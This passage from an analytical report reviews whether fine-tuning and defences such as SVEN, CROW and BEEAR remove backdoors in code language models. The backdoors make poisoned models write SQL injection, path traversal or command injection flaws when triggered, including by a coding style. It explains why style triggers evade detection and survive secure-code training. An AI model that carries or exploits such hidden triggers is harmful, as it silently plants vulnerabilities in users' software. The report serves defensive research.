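The attacker's choice of code may explain the difference. In the original attack, the vulnerable SQL is a parameterised query, normally the safe form, with a small mistake that removes the protection. Training a model to prefer parameterised queries could therefore steer it towards the attacker's version as easily as away from it. For path traversal, the attack swaps one function for another, so secure examples directly contradict the attack's choice.

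Another possible explanation is the scoring. Aghakhani and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote the exact flaw they had planted, while Lee and colleagues appear to count any detected instance of the weakness. An analyser that accepts parameterised queries as safe would miss the planted flaw and find only ordinary SQL injection, so the SQL row would not measure the backdoor. Lee and colleagues do not say which kind of SQL flaw the model wrote, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

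### No untriggered comparison

Lee and colleagues describe all 36 prompts as triggered. They report no matching prompts without the trigger, so readers cannot calculate a trigger gap from their results. They also do not report how unpoisoned CodeGen responds to the same 36 prompts.

On the 81 prompts that Lee and colleagues used for the rest of their study, 35% of the unpoisoned model's programs that compiled had a security flaw. In a study by He and Vechev, the rate was about 40% on a different set of prompts. The model would therefore probably have produced some of the 19 vulnerable programs without the poisoning.

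The high rate of vulnerable code also suggests that Lee and colleagues' count may include ordinary mistakes. They report vulnerable code on 53% of prompts. Aghakhani and colleagues' method made a 2.7-billion-parameter model produce the planted flaw at least once in ten attempts on about 19% of prompts. Model size or training could also explain part of this difference.

Their results on unpoisoned CodeGen give a rough idea of how much of the improvement was unrelated to the backdoor. Prompt tuning lowered the share of compiling programs that had a flaw from 35% to 22%. On the poisoned model, it lowered the share of prompts that produced vulnerable code from 53% to 19%. The larger fall suggests that tuning weakened the backdoor as well as the model's ordinary tendency to write insecure code, although the prompts differ and the poisoned-model results may include programs that do not compile.

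### The trigger was probably in the tuning data

Unlike clean fine-tuning, the secure-code tuning here probably included the trigger, because the trigger was a common programming situation. Lee and colleagues found 7,695 cross-site scripting flaws in their raw data, mostly in web templates and interface code. They repaired these files before training on them. The poisoned model was therefore probably trained on many examples of its trigger, each followed by secure code.

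A rough estimate supports this. Aghakhani and colleagues searched about 246,000 Python files from GitHub for places where their attack could apply. If Py150k has a similar mix, the tuning set would contain around 770 files that use the safe function for web pages, 490 that load data safely and 50 that use the safe function for sending files. The corresponding weaknesses declined in the same order, with cross-site scripting falling most, followed by unsafe deserialisation and then path traversal. This would be expected if the model were relearning correct answers to triggered prompts, but three weaknesses are too few to establish a pattern.

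If so, the experiment is weak evidence about a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in public code. Aghakhani and colleagues built such a backdoor, with a trigger that included text found only in a particular developer's files. After one pass through the poisoned training data, it worked about as well as the general version. Lee and colleagues did not test that backdoor. The next section covers secure-code tuning against a coding-style trigger, which is a harder case for the same reason.

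### Secure examples or just more training?

Another missing comparison is with a poisoned model tuned on ordinary code not screened for security. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the examples being secure.

In Aghakhani and colleagues' path traversal experiment, more training weakened the backdoor without any attempt to remove it. After two passes through the training data, their 350-million-parameter model produced the planted flaw at least once in ten attempts on 52.5% of prompts. After ten passes, the rate was 17.5%, although the poisoned examples were still in the data.

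They also tried a deliberate defence, deleting the 4% of neurons in part of the network that were least active on clean code and then training the model for ten passes on 10,000 clean files. The rate fell from 55% to 25%, so nearly half of the backdoor's effect survived. Simply continuing the original training reduced the rate by at least as much. By the estimate above, only about four of the clean files would have contained the safe file-sending function, so this defence was much closer to ordinary clean fine-tuning than to secure-code tuning.

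### Did the tuned models still write working code?

Lee and colleagues tested the poisoned model on HumanEval before tuning and found no loss of ability. They do not report its HumanEval score after tuning or how many of its 36 programs worked, though they report both for unpoisoned CodeGen 6B.

| Method | Programs that compile | HumanEval, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 26.0% |
| LoRA | 52.1% | 26.3% |
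| QLoRA | 45.3% | 23.5% |
| Prefix tuning | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 60.3% | 28.8% |
| P-tuning | 53.3% | 26.3% |
| (IA)³ | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| SVEN | 59.7% | 26.5% |

The two methods that did best against the backdoor also improved these scores. If the poisoned model responded to tuning in the same way, a general loss of coding ability is unlikely to explain their results.

However, He and Vechev found that SVEN slightly lowered the HumanEval score of a CodeGen model of about the same size, from 18.6% to 16.9%. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which prefix tuning made generated code less likely to work correctly. HumanEval could also miss the relevant damage, because its exercises do not involve databases or web pages. A model that avoided SQL injection by leaving out the database query would not score lower on HumanEval.

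The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, also makes the comparison harder. Prompt tuning reduced the share of unpoisoned CodeGen's programs that compiled and were secure from 27.2% to 19.8% at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, but raised it from 42.0% to 67.9% at a temperature of 1. Lee and colleagues do not give the temperature for the poisoning test, so developers who use a low temperature cannot assume that prompt tuning would help.

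### The original weights still contain the backdoor

Freezing the original weights means these methods take less compute to train, but they cannot erase anything stored in those weights. They can at most achieve what this report calls suppression. He and Vechev present the frozen weights as an advantage of SVEN, since users can attach or detach a prefix as they like. But anyone who loads a poisoned model without the prefix gets the original backdoor at full strength. The same is true of the other methods when the addition is stored separately.

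A company could keep the addition permanently attached, but later training might weaken its effect. Lee and colleagues measured each model once and did no further training, so they did not test this. In the Llama experiments, a backdoor that had stopped appearing came back after training on ordinary answers, which gives some reason for concern.

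## Training on secure scripts when the trigger is a coding style

Tran and colleagues planted backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter code model, using the formatting of the user's own code as the trigger. Fine-tuning the model on 8,000 secure scripts lowered the attack success rate only from 86% to 81%, averaged over five kinds of weakness. But the same training did not make the model's code any safer when the trigger was absent, so it was a weak test of what secure-code tuning can do.

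### A trigger with no string to search for

A coding style is a set of layout rules, such as where to break a long line and how far to indent the next one. Changing a program's style doesn't change how it runs. Popular Python styles include Black, PEP 8, Yapf and the guides published by Google and Facebook. Many programmers use a formatter, a tool that applies a style automatically. Tran and colleagues reviewed the most popular Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% require contributors to follow a style.

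A style trigger is already in the prompt whenever a developer who uses that style asks the model to finish a function, whereas someone has to add a trigger phrase. The style also runs through the whole file, so deleting any one line leaves most of the trigger in place. When Tran and colleagues altered some of the formatter's settings, one backdoor's attack success rate dropped from about 97% to about 91%, and it dropped further as they altered more.

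Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, studied a related kind of trigger, an unusual but equivalent way of writing a piece of code. They tested four detectors that look for poisoned examples in training data. For the CodeT5 model, the detectors caught an average of 18% of the examples with style triggers, compared with 52% to 66% of those with inserted names or useless code. A company that downloads a finished model usually can't run these detectors because it has no access to the poisoned data.

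Ye and colleagues point out that formatters undo triggers made of spacing or line breaks, but this doesn't help when the trigger is a formatter's normal output. In one of their tests, rewriting all the code to use an alternative to the trigger pattern cut the attack success rate from 89% to 7%, while rewriting it to use the trigger pattern raised the rate to 99%. They rewrote the code before training, but something similar could happen with a model that is already poisoned. Reformatting every prompt with Black might disable a backdoor triggered by Yapf's style, while a company that formatted all its code with Yapf would activate the backdoor in every file.

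Defenders can test for a style trigger more easily than for a secret phrase because there are only a few popular styles. A company could reformat the same test prompts in each style and compare the rates of insecure code. This would miss a backdoor tied to one organisation's private style, but it would probably expose the backdoors below, where most of the gaps between those rates exceed 50 points.

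### The backdoors before further training

Tran and colleagues poisoned four open-weight models, with a separate backdoor for each of five weaknesses. Two of these have not appeared above: improper input validation (CWE-20), where a program fails to check the data it receives, and operating-system command injection (CWE-78), which lets an attacker run commands on the computer that hosts the program. The table gives the percentage of completions that were vulnerable, first with the Yapf trigger and then for code in no particular style. The test set has 800 generated scripts for each weakness.

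| Weakness | CodeQwen1.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 97.6 / 2.8 | 82.5 / 9.1 | 94.9 / 3.2 | 95.4 / 4.0 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 85.8 / 13.2 | 75.8 / 9.5 | 87.6 / 12.8 | 89.8 / 13.1 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 90.7 / 22.3 | 68.9 / 33.7 | 93.0 / 24.4 | 89.7 / 22.6 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 85.8 / 23.8 | 67.8 / 13.6 | 94.1 / 17.7 | 93.1 / 14.3 |
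| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 72.4 / 17.2 | 27.5 / 13.8 | 67.2 / 25.3 | 71.7 / 18.0 |

When the researchers added safety instructions asking for secure code to the 32B model's prompts, none of its rates changed by more than half a percentage point.

They report fine-tuning defences only for the smallest model, CodeQwen1.5. They also limited the BEEAR defence to that model, because BEEAR takes a lot of compute to run. (It left the average triggered rate at about 80%, and a later section covers it.) Compute does not explain the missing fine-tuning results for the larger models, since the team had already fine-tuned those models on more data than the defences use to plant the backdoors.

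### Training on 8,000 secure scripts

The secure scripts came from the dataset of Anthropic's 2024 study. Tran and colleagues chose them to represent code without the trigger, so this was clean fine-tuning. Each training answer began with a note that the input followed no particular style. The first column of figures shows how often the original, unpoisoned model wrote vulnerable code on the triggered prompts. Tran and colleagues do not give this rate for SQL injection.

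| Weakness | Original model, triggered | Triggered, before and after | Untriggered, before and after | Trigger gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 3.3% | 97.6% → 97.8% | 2.8% → 2.8% | 94.8 → 95.0 |
| Path traversal | 37.8% | 85.8% → 81.9% | 13.2% → 13.7% | 72.6 → 68.2 |
| Command injection | 34.0% | 90.7% → 82.3% | 22.3% → 41.6% | 68.4 → 40.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 21.9% | 85.8% → 84.6% | 23.8% → 27.0% | 62.0 → 57.6 |
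| SQL injection | – | 72.4% → 60.2% | 17.2% → 16.5% | 55.2 → 43.7 |

For the four weaknesses with a known original rate, at least 85% of the increase caused by poisoning survived, and for input validation all of it did.

Tran and colleagues' description of these results does not quite match their figures. They write that the poisoned model still exceeds 75% vulnerable completions, but the rate for SQL injection was 60.2%. They also describe the effect as slightly stronger for cross-site scripting, where the triggered rate fell by only 1.2 points. If each rate comes from 800 prompts, the standard error of each change is about two points, so the drops for SQL injection and command injection are clear, the drop for path traversal is borderline, and the drop for cross-site scripting could easily be chance.

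SQL injection fell the most, whereas none of the seven tuning methods reduced it in the CodeGen experiment. The SQL backdoor was initially the weakest of the five, which may have made it easier to reduce.

The command-injection result needs more caution. In the table, training on secure code nearly doubled the untriggered rate, to well above the original model's 30.1%. But the same two figures, 82.3% and 41.6%, also appear in the paper's results for a different training set, described below. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. This row accounts for more than half of the narrowing in the average trigger gap, so that average is not a reliable measure of the defence.

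### How strong was the defence?

The rate of vulnerable code on untriggered prompts, which secure-code tuning is meant to lower, fell for only one of the five weaknesses, SQL injection, and by less than a percentage point. It could have fallen further, because the poisoned model still wrote vulnerable code on 13% to 24% of untriggered prompts for four of the five. If the training had little effect on the model's ordinary security mistakes, its failure to remove the backdoor is much less surprising.

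One possible reason is that few, if any, of the 8,000 scripts involved database queries, file paths or the other situations in which the five weaknesses arise. Training on a secure script that sorts a list, for example, does not show a model how to write a safe SQL query. Tran and colleagues do not report how many of the scripts involved these situations.

The format of the examples probably weakened the training further. Each one paired code in no particular style with a secure completion, which the poisoned model had already learned to produce for such code. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in response to its errors, so examples that the model already handles well change it very little.

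The amount of training was also modest. Planting each backdoor took 1.7 to 4.1 times as many examples as the secure-code training, not counting a much larger set of ordinary code that Tran and colleagues used beforehand. They fine-tuned with LoRA at the learning rate they had used for the poisoning. They report no other setting and don't give the number of passes through the secure scripts. The Llama experiments showed that removal can depend strongly on the learning rate, so we can infer little from a single setting about what a determined defender could achieve. More aggressive training might also have damaged the model, and without coding scores after fine-tuning, which the researchers don't report, we can't tell how much damage even this run did.

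The paper's purpose is to present an attack. The researchers tried several ways of planting the backdoor and kept the one that worked best, but they made no comparable search for a good defence. In a summary for general readers, Tran and colleagues write that the attack "defeated existing defenses", including protective fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result supports only the narrower claim that one fairly light run on general secure code left most of the backdoor in place. This is still useful, because a company that doesn't suspect a backdoor might well do no more than that.

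Errors by CodeQL, the static analyser that Tran and colleagues used here too, are unlikely to overturn that claim. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) checked 44 generated Python programs by hand and found that CodeQL had caught only 2 of the 21 vulnerable ones, though it raised no false alarms. Missed flaws would make the true triggered rate higher than the reported one, so they would not make a removed backdoor appear to have survived. But they could exaggerate the 12-point fall for SQL injection.

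### Secure scripts in the trigger style

Tran and colleagues also tried a defence whose training data included the trigger. They took about 8,000 secure scripts from the same dataset and formatted them in five popular styles, roughly 1,500 in each. One style was Yapf, the trigger, so about a fifth of the examples paired it with secure code. They tested this defence on four of the five backdoors, leaving out SQL injection.

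| Weakness | Triggered, before and after | Untriggered, before and after | Trigger gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 97.6% → 88.6% | 2.8% → 20.5% | 94.8 → 68.1 |
| Path traversal | 85.8% → 83.4% | 13.2% → 18.5% | 72.6 → 64.9 |
| Command injection | 90.7% → 82.3% | 22.3% → 41.6% | 68.4 → 40.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% → 84.4% | 23.8% → 27.0% | 62.0 → 57.4 |

All four trigger gaps narrowed, but mostly because the model wrote vulnerable code more often on untriggered prompts. For input validation, the gap shrank by nearly 27 points, about 18 of which came from the rise in the untriggered rate. A developer whose code did not contain the trigger was now seven times as likely as before to receive a vulnerable completion.

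It is unclear why secure examples would have this effect. Every script in this training set had a recognised style, so none of them reinforced writing secure code for unformatted input. Training on many styles may also have made the model worse at distinguishing Yapf from everything else, allowing the vulnerable behaviour to spread. Tran and colleagues did not test either explanation.

It is harder to explain why the triggered behaviour survived here than in the main test, because this time the model saw about 1,500 counterexamples. In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, training on friendly answers to prompts that seem to have contained the trigger almost completely removed a hostile phrase. But a friendly answer directly contradicts a hostile one, while a secure Yapf script contradicts an SQL or path-traversal backdoor only if it performs the kind of task the backdoor affects. If few of the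 scripts did, the model could learn to complete them correctly and still write vulnerable code where the attacker wanted it.

A better test would use secure examples of the targeted tasks, each formatted in every popular style. A defender could build this dataset without knowing which style was the trigger, or even whether there was one.

### SVEN and broken code

SVEN, the learned secure-coding prefix from the CodeGen experiment, lowered the attack success rate far more, to about 20%, but it also reduced the share of programs that compiled from 99% to 53%. Tran and colleagues conclude that the attack success rate fell because so much of the code was broken, and they reject SVEN as impractical.

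Broken code seems to explain only part of the drop in the average attack success rate, from about 87% before SVEN to 20% after it. If SVEN had only stopped programs from compiling, and each of those programs counted as harmless, the rate would have fallen to about 47%. The rest of the drop must have another cause. SVEN may have made some of the code more secure, or it may have produced programs that compiled but no longer did their job. Tran and colleagues do not report how many of the programs worked or the untriggered rate under SVEN, and without that rate readers cannot calculate a trigger gap.

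Other researchers have seen SVEN remove vulnerabilities by removing the code that contained them. Dai and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-Coder and inspected 69 programs that had gone from working but insecure to secure but broken. In about three quarters of them, the vulnerable code had disappeared. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) found in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* that SVEN raised the share of a CodeGen model's programs that counted as secure by 18 points, to 72%, but raised the share that were both secure and correct by only 3 points, to 29%. He and Vechev, who created SVEN, say it preserves a model's ability to write working code, but they measured security and correctness on separate sets of tasks.

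Even so, SVEN does not always do as much damage as Tran and colleagues saw. In Lee and colleagues' tests on unpoisoned CodeGen, it increased the share of programs that compiled. Part of the difference may be that He and Vechev designed SVEN for models that continue a piece of code, whereas Tran and colleagues poisoned models that follow instructions. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) adapted SVEN to such models for a fair comparison, by retraining all the weights instead of a prefix and using training data in an instruction format. Tran and colleagues tuned only a prefix and mention no such adaptation. A version of SVEN that suited the model better might break less code, but nobody has tested whether it would also weaken the backdoor.

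## Ordinary clean fine-tuning and consistency training on CodeLlama

Training on Tran and colleagues' 8,000 secure scripts left most of a coding-style backdoor in place. Fine-tuning on far less data worked better against a different backdoor in *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024). The researchers poisoned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama, Meta's family of open-weight code models, so that a made-up word in the prompt made the model add a harmless line to its Python code. Clean fine-tuning on 100 ordinary questions and answers cut the attack success rate from 63% to 3% on the smaller model and from 73% to 10% on the larger one. CROW, the defence that the paper introduces, cut it to 1% and 3%.

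These are the best results so far for later training against a code backdoor. But they come from an easier case than insecure code, and the same fine-tuning had no effect on several of the paper's other backdoors.

### A printed line in place of a vulnerability

The added line only prints a short message, so it is a marker payload. A researcher can score it without a static analyser. An unpoisoned model would almost never write that line by chance, so nearly all of the measured rate must come from the poisoning.

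The experiment therefore tests whether the trigger still sets off a learned response, not whether a model has stopped writing subtly vulnerable code. No task requires the printed line. In the SQL example from the first section, the program needs the vulnerable line, which differs from the safe one by a few characters.

A model that goes back to writing normal code will stop printing the message, but it may still write a vulnerable query, as unpoisoned models often do.

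### Results on the two code models

Min and colleagues compared four defences: clean fine-tuning, CROW, pruning and quantisation. Clean fine-tuning and CROW used the same 100 examples from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions that also appeared in the Llama experiments. Pruning removed the 35% of weights closest to zero by setting them to zero. Quantisation reduced the precision of each weight to four bits. The helpfulness scores come from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which a model marks the answers out of ten.

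| Defence | 7B: attack success | 7B: helpfulness | 13B: attack success | 13B: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.41% | 3.00 | 72.97% | 3.18 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 3.07% | 4.76 | 9.92% | 4.83 |
| Pruning | 33.02% | 2.99 | 72.41% | 3.33 |
| Quantisation | 33.33% | 2.98 | 73.53% | 3.26 |
| CROW | 0.87% | 3.95 | 2.99% | 4.53 |

Pruning and quantisation halved the rate on the 7B model but had no visible effect on the 13B model, so a company that compresses a model to save memory cannot rely on compression to weaken a backdoor.

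CROW did better than clean fine-tuning on both models, but its advantage on the 7B model may be due to chance. If each rate came from about 150 prompts, around five attacks would have succeeded on the 7B model after fine-tuning and around one after CROW. On the 13B model, the numbers would be about 15 and 4. That difference is roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real.

Both models also scored higher on MT-Bench, which measures helpfulness, after fine-tuning than after CROW. Min and colleagues' claim that CROW preserves helpfulness is true in comparison with the poisoned models, but the 7B model scored about 0.8 points lower after CROW than after plain fine-tuning on the same data. Coding is only one of the subjects in MT-Bench, so these scores are not good evidence about whether the models' programs still worked.

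### How CROW trains a model

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's layers then update this list in sequence. The list after each layer is called the hidden state, and h(l, t) denotes the hidden state of token *t* after layer *l*.

CROW penalises abrupt changes from one layer to the next. It measures them with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss at layer *l* is

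c(l) = (1/T) · Σ [ 1 − cos( h(l, t), h(l−1, t) ) ], summed over all tokens *t*

and the consistency loss is the average over the layers from the second to the last, layer *N*:

L_cons = (1/(N−1)) · Σ c(l), summed over *l* = 2, …, N

A low value means that each layer turns the hidden states only slightly.

The defender has only clean examples, which do not set off the backdoor. CROW therefore disturbs the embeddings *e* to imitate the disruption that a trigger might cause. It computes the gradient *G* of the consistency loss with respect to the embeddings, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. It then moves every number in the embeddings by a fixed amount ε in that direction:

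e_adv = e + ε · sign(G)

Min and colleagues set ε to 0.1. They run the disturbed embeddings through the model and calculate the consistency loss again, now called L_adv. The weights are then adjusted to reduce

L_total = L_LM + α · L_adv

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the undisturbed example. This first term keeps the model giving sensible answers, and α sets how much the second term counts. For the code backdoor, α was 5.5. The whole procedure takes less than four minutes on one A100, a processor common in AI data centres.

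CROW resembles adversarial training, but it searches for the disturbance that most disrupts the model's layers, without checking whether that disturbance makes the model misbehave. BEEAR, covered in the next section, searches directly for disturbances that cause misbehaviour.

The disturbance does matter. Min and colleagues also tried the consistency loss without it on Llama-2-7B, an older general-purpose model from Meta that they had poisoned to refuse reasonable requests containing the made-up word. That version left an attack success rate of 49%, compared with 20% for the full method.

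### Why consistency might weaken a trigger

The idea came from measurements on Llama-2-7B. Min and colleagues compared how similar successive hidden states were for prompts with and without the trigger. The trigger made little difference in a clean model but caused clear disruptions in poisoned models from the first few layers onwards. For a backdoor that made the model insult users, the disruption peaked in layers 6 to 16, and for the refusal backdoor it grew stronger towards the end of the network.

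They conjecture that backdoors are often a form of overfitting, in which the model learns the triggered response from a few poisoned examples without integrating it with the rest of what it knows. The trigger therefore makes the model's processing deviate from its usual pattern. Training the layers to change hidden states smoothly should make this deviation harder to produce.

Their mathematical argument follows the trigger's effect through the layers. Suppose the trigger changes the embeddings by δ(0), and the resulting change after layer *l* is δ(l). Min and colleagues assume a linear approximation, in which a layer's output changes in proportion to its input:

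δ(l) ≈ J(l) · δ(l−1)

Here J(l) is a matrix that describes how sensitive the layer is to each part of its input. The norm of J(l) is the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge a change, so the largest possible change at the end is the original change multiplied by the norms for all the layers. If every layer could enlarge a change by 20%, 32 layers could enlarge it by a factor of about 340. At 5% per layer, the factor would be less than five. Consistency training is supposed to keep the norms close to one, so that a trigger's effect cannot grow large enough to redirect the answer.

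The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and adding a word to a prompt may not be a small change, because the word has its own embedding and attention carries information from it to later tokens. The argument also depends on a limit on how much a layer's output changes when the input changes, whereas the loss compares successive hidden states for the same input. Training on 100 disturbed examples encourages such a limit but cannot guarantee it for a trigger not included in the training.

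So the theory gives a reason to try CROW, but the evidence that it works has to come from the measured attack success rates. Even if the theory held exactly, CROW would only stop a trigger's effect from growing. Changing a few characters in a database query to create a vulnerability may require a much smaller internal change than inserting an unrelated marker line. If so, the vulnerability would be harder to suppress than the marker. Min and colleagues made their layer measurements on insults and refusals, so those measurements do not settle the question.

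### Choosing α without knowing the backdoor

The strength of the defence depends on α. On the 7B code model, an α of 0.5 left an attack success rate of 4.35%, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The rate was 1.61% at α = 3 and zero at α = 7. But helpfulness had dropped to 3.50 at α = 7, and at α = 11 it was 3.23, not much better than the untreated model's 3.00.

Min and colleagues chose α by experiment, using 5.5 for insults and code but 11 for refusals. A real defender could not tune α this way without the trigger. Setting α high to be safe would lose most of the helpfulness that the training examples could have added.

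Even with α chosen this way, some backdoors partly survived. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B, which required three trigger phrases at once, still worked on 25% of prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test CROW against an attacker who knows about it and plants a backdoor that disturbs the layers less.

### The same fine-tuning on other backdoors

Clean fine-tuning looks like a strong defence in the code results, but not in Min and colleagues' results on general-purpose models. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage for backdoors that used the same made-up word as the code backdoor. Mistral-7B is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

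| Model | Triggered behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Insult | 65.00% | 21.70% | 0.53% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 94.50% | 98.45% | 19.63% |
| Llama-2-13B | Insult | 74.49% | 24.28% | 2.65% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 91.50% | 85.28% | 2.50% |
| Mistral-7B | Insult | 92.30% | 99.49% | 0.96% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 92.10% | 92.26% | 2.53% |

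On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning removed two thirds of the insult backdoor but left the refusal backdoor slightly stronger. The paper tested five trigger designs. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the attack success rate rose after fine-tuning for six of the 20 backdoors. Most of these increases are small, and the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning had no effect on those backdoors.

In both code models and both Llama models with the insult backdoor, fine-tuning raised helpfulness by more than 1.6 points, and the backdoor lost at least two thirds of its strength. In the other four models in the table, helpfulness rose by about one point at most, and the attack success rate changed by less than eight points. One possible explanation is that poisoned models that gave poor ordinary answers had more to learn from the clean examples, so training changed them more.

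This cannot be the whole explanation. With a different trigger, fine-tuning cut a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B from 90.89% to 1.10%, while helpfulness fell slightly, from 5.00 to 4.87. These results don't let a defender predict which backdoors clean fine-tuning will remove.

### Is training on 100 examples a fair test?

The 100-example test compares CROW and fine-tuning fairly because both had the same data, but it is informative about persistence only when the backdoor disappears. If 100 examples nearly remove the printed line, a company that trains on many thousands will probably do at least as well, although the Llama experiments showed that a backdoor can return as training continues. A refusal backdoor that survives 100 examples might not survive 10,000.

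The number of training examples does not by itself determine how much a planted behaviour weakens. Training on 500 examples weakened the planted behaviour far more in Basani, Tan and Li's experiments than training on 8,000 did in Tran and colleagues', though the experiments also differed in trigger, payload and training data.

The learning rate also made a large difference in an older study, as it did in the Llama experiments. In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in two small code models, PLBART and CodeT5, during their general training. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data for specific tasks, as a customer would. For one PLBART backdoor, they tracked the attack success rate over 30,000 steps of training on bug fixing. At the learning rates developers normally use for such models, the success rate fell at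 first and then levelled off near 65%. At learning rates at least ten times higher, it dropped sharply within about 1,000 steps.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned with a batch size of 16, so 1,000 steps cover 16,000 examples, 160 times the 100 that Min and colleagues used. A test that stopped after 100 examples would not have shown the sharp drop or the plateau. A fair test of clean fine-tuning would vary both the learning rate and the amount of data.

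### Earlier code models

Li and colleagues' main finding was that backdoors can survive fine-tuning for a new task. Their triggers made a model insert a faulty loop, delete a statement or change an operator, such as from "equal" to "not equal". After clean fine-tuning to translate Java into C#, the poisoned CodeT5 inserted the loop on 96% of triggered inputs, deleted the statement on 87% and changed the operator on 66%. Survival varied by task, and the model changed the operator on only 14% of triggered inputs when it wrote Java from English descriptions.

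One of their defences reset the last layers of the poisoned PLBART to random values before fine-tuning it for the same translation job. The loop-insertion backdoor fell from 94% to 0%, but the deletion backdoor rose from 61% to 70%. A marker payload such as a printed line is an insertion, whereas many real vulnerabilities are missing checks, so a defence that passes a test with a marker payload could fail against a backdoor that makes the model leave something out. However, resetting layers is much cruder than fine-tuning or CROW, and it made the models noticeably worse at translation.

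*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied models that judge code instead of writing it, either by looking for defects or by deciding whether two programs do the same thing. The trigger was a particular function or variable name, which made a defect detector pass faulty code as sound. Clean fine-tuning on a tenth of the original training data left the attack success rate between 92% and 99% in all 12 combinations of two attacks, three models and the two tasks.

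The paper's own method, EliBadCode, searches for a name that reverses the model's verdicts, then trains the model to give the correct verdict when that name is present. This reduced the rate to between 0.15% and 8.13% in the same 12 cases.

Clean fine-tuning failed here, but Sun and colleagues ran it with the same settings as EliBadCode, which updates only the model's last layer. Retraining all the weights might have worked better. However, EliBadCode succeeded under the same restriction, which suggests that the important difference was that its training data included an approximation of the trigger.

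EliBadCode is hard to apply to insecure-code backdoors. It searches for the trigger by trying each output label the attacker might have wanted, and a defect detector has only two. A model that writes code could produce countless vulnerable programs, so the defender would first have to guess what the attacker wanted it to write.

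## Adversarial training on internal states: the BEEAR experiment

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) searches for the change that a trigger causes inside the model, whereas EliBadCode searches for the trigger itself. BEEAR then trains the model to behave well despite that change. The poisoned model wrote vulnerable code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before this training and on none afterwards. But when Tran and colleagues tried BEEAR on their coding-style backdoors, it did little better than clean fine-tuning.

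### Searching for the trigger in the prompt

In adversarial training on prompts, a program searches for text that makes the model misbehave when added to a request. If the program finds the backdoor's trigger, training the model to answer well when the trigger is present directly counters the backdoor behavior.

The program is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^54 triggers of 12 tokens. The program can also make the model misbehave without the trigger, because even unpoisoned models misbehave on some odd inputs. With a coding model, it might settle on a phrase asking for the shortest possible code, which leads the model to skip security checks. Training on that phrase would fix a real fault, and the model would then pass the defender's test, but the backdoor would still work.

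Entrants in a 2023 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, ran into this problem. They received poisoned models and the exact text that each backdoor produced, and had to work out the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that recovering the real triggers was much harder than finding other inputs that produced the same text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on the same challenge in which the best score for similarity to the real triggers was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. Someone defending a coding model would usually know even less than the entrants, because vulnerable code has no fixed wording.

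Zeng and colleagues compared prompt search with BEEAR on two backdoors that made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests. Both backdoors used the same 12-token trigger, one at the end of the prompt and the other at the start. The prompt search always added its text at the end. The table gives the share of 120 triggered requests that received an answer GPT-4 judged fully harmful.

| Defence | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start |
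|---|---|---|
| None | 83.33% | 76.67% |
| Prompt search, 3 tokens | 55.00% | 78.33% |
| Prompt search, 12 tokens | 3.33% | 71.67% |
| BEEAR | 4.17% | 7.50% |

Prompt search worked as well as BEEAR when its text matched the trigger in both length and position. It had no clear effect when the position was wrong, since a drop from 76.67% to 71.67% could easily be chance with 120 requests.

A defender could also run the search at the start of the prompt, which might well have stopped the second backdoor. But an attacker can scatter a trigger through the text, and a coding style used as a trigger has no single position. Prompt search is also slow, with the 12-token search taking more than 200 times as long as BEEAR.

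### What a trigger changes inside the model

BEEAR, like CROW, works on the model's hidden states. Zeng and colleagues took six poisoned models and compared hidden states after layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger. They plotted the results in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Within each model, the trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. Its effect is therefore approximately the same as adding one fixed list of numbers, δ, to the hidden state *h*:

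h(prompt with trigger) ≈ h(prompt) + δ

If this holds, a defender who finds δ can train the model to ignore it without ever learning what the trigger is.

A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in a hidden state, but later measurements support the idea. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests, and compared the average shift each trigger caused in the hidden states. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two styles of prose. For triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted word and a style, it was often between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers caution that some of this similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar answers.

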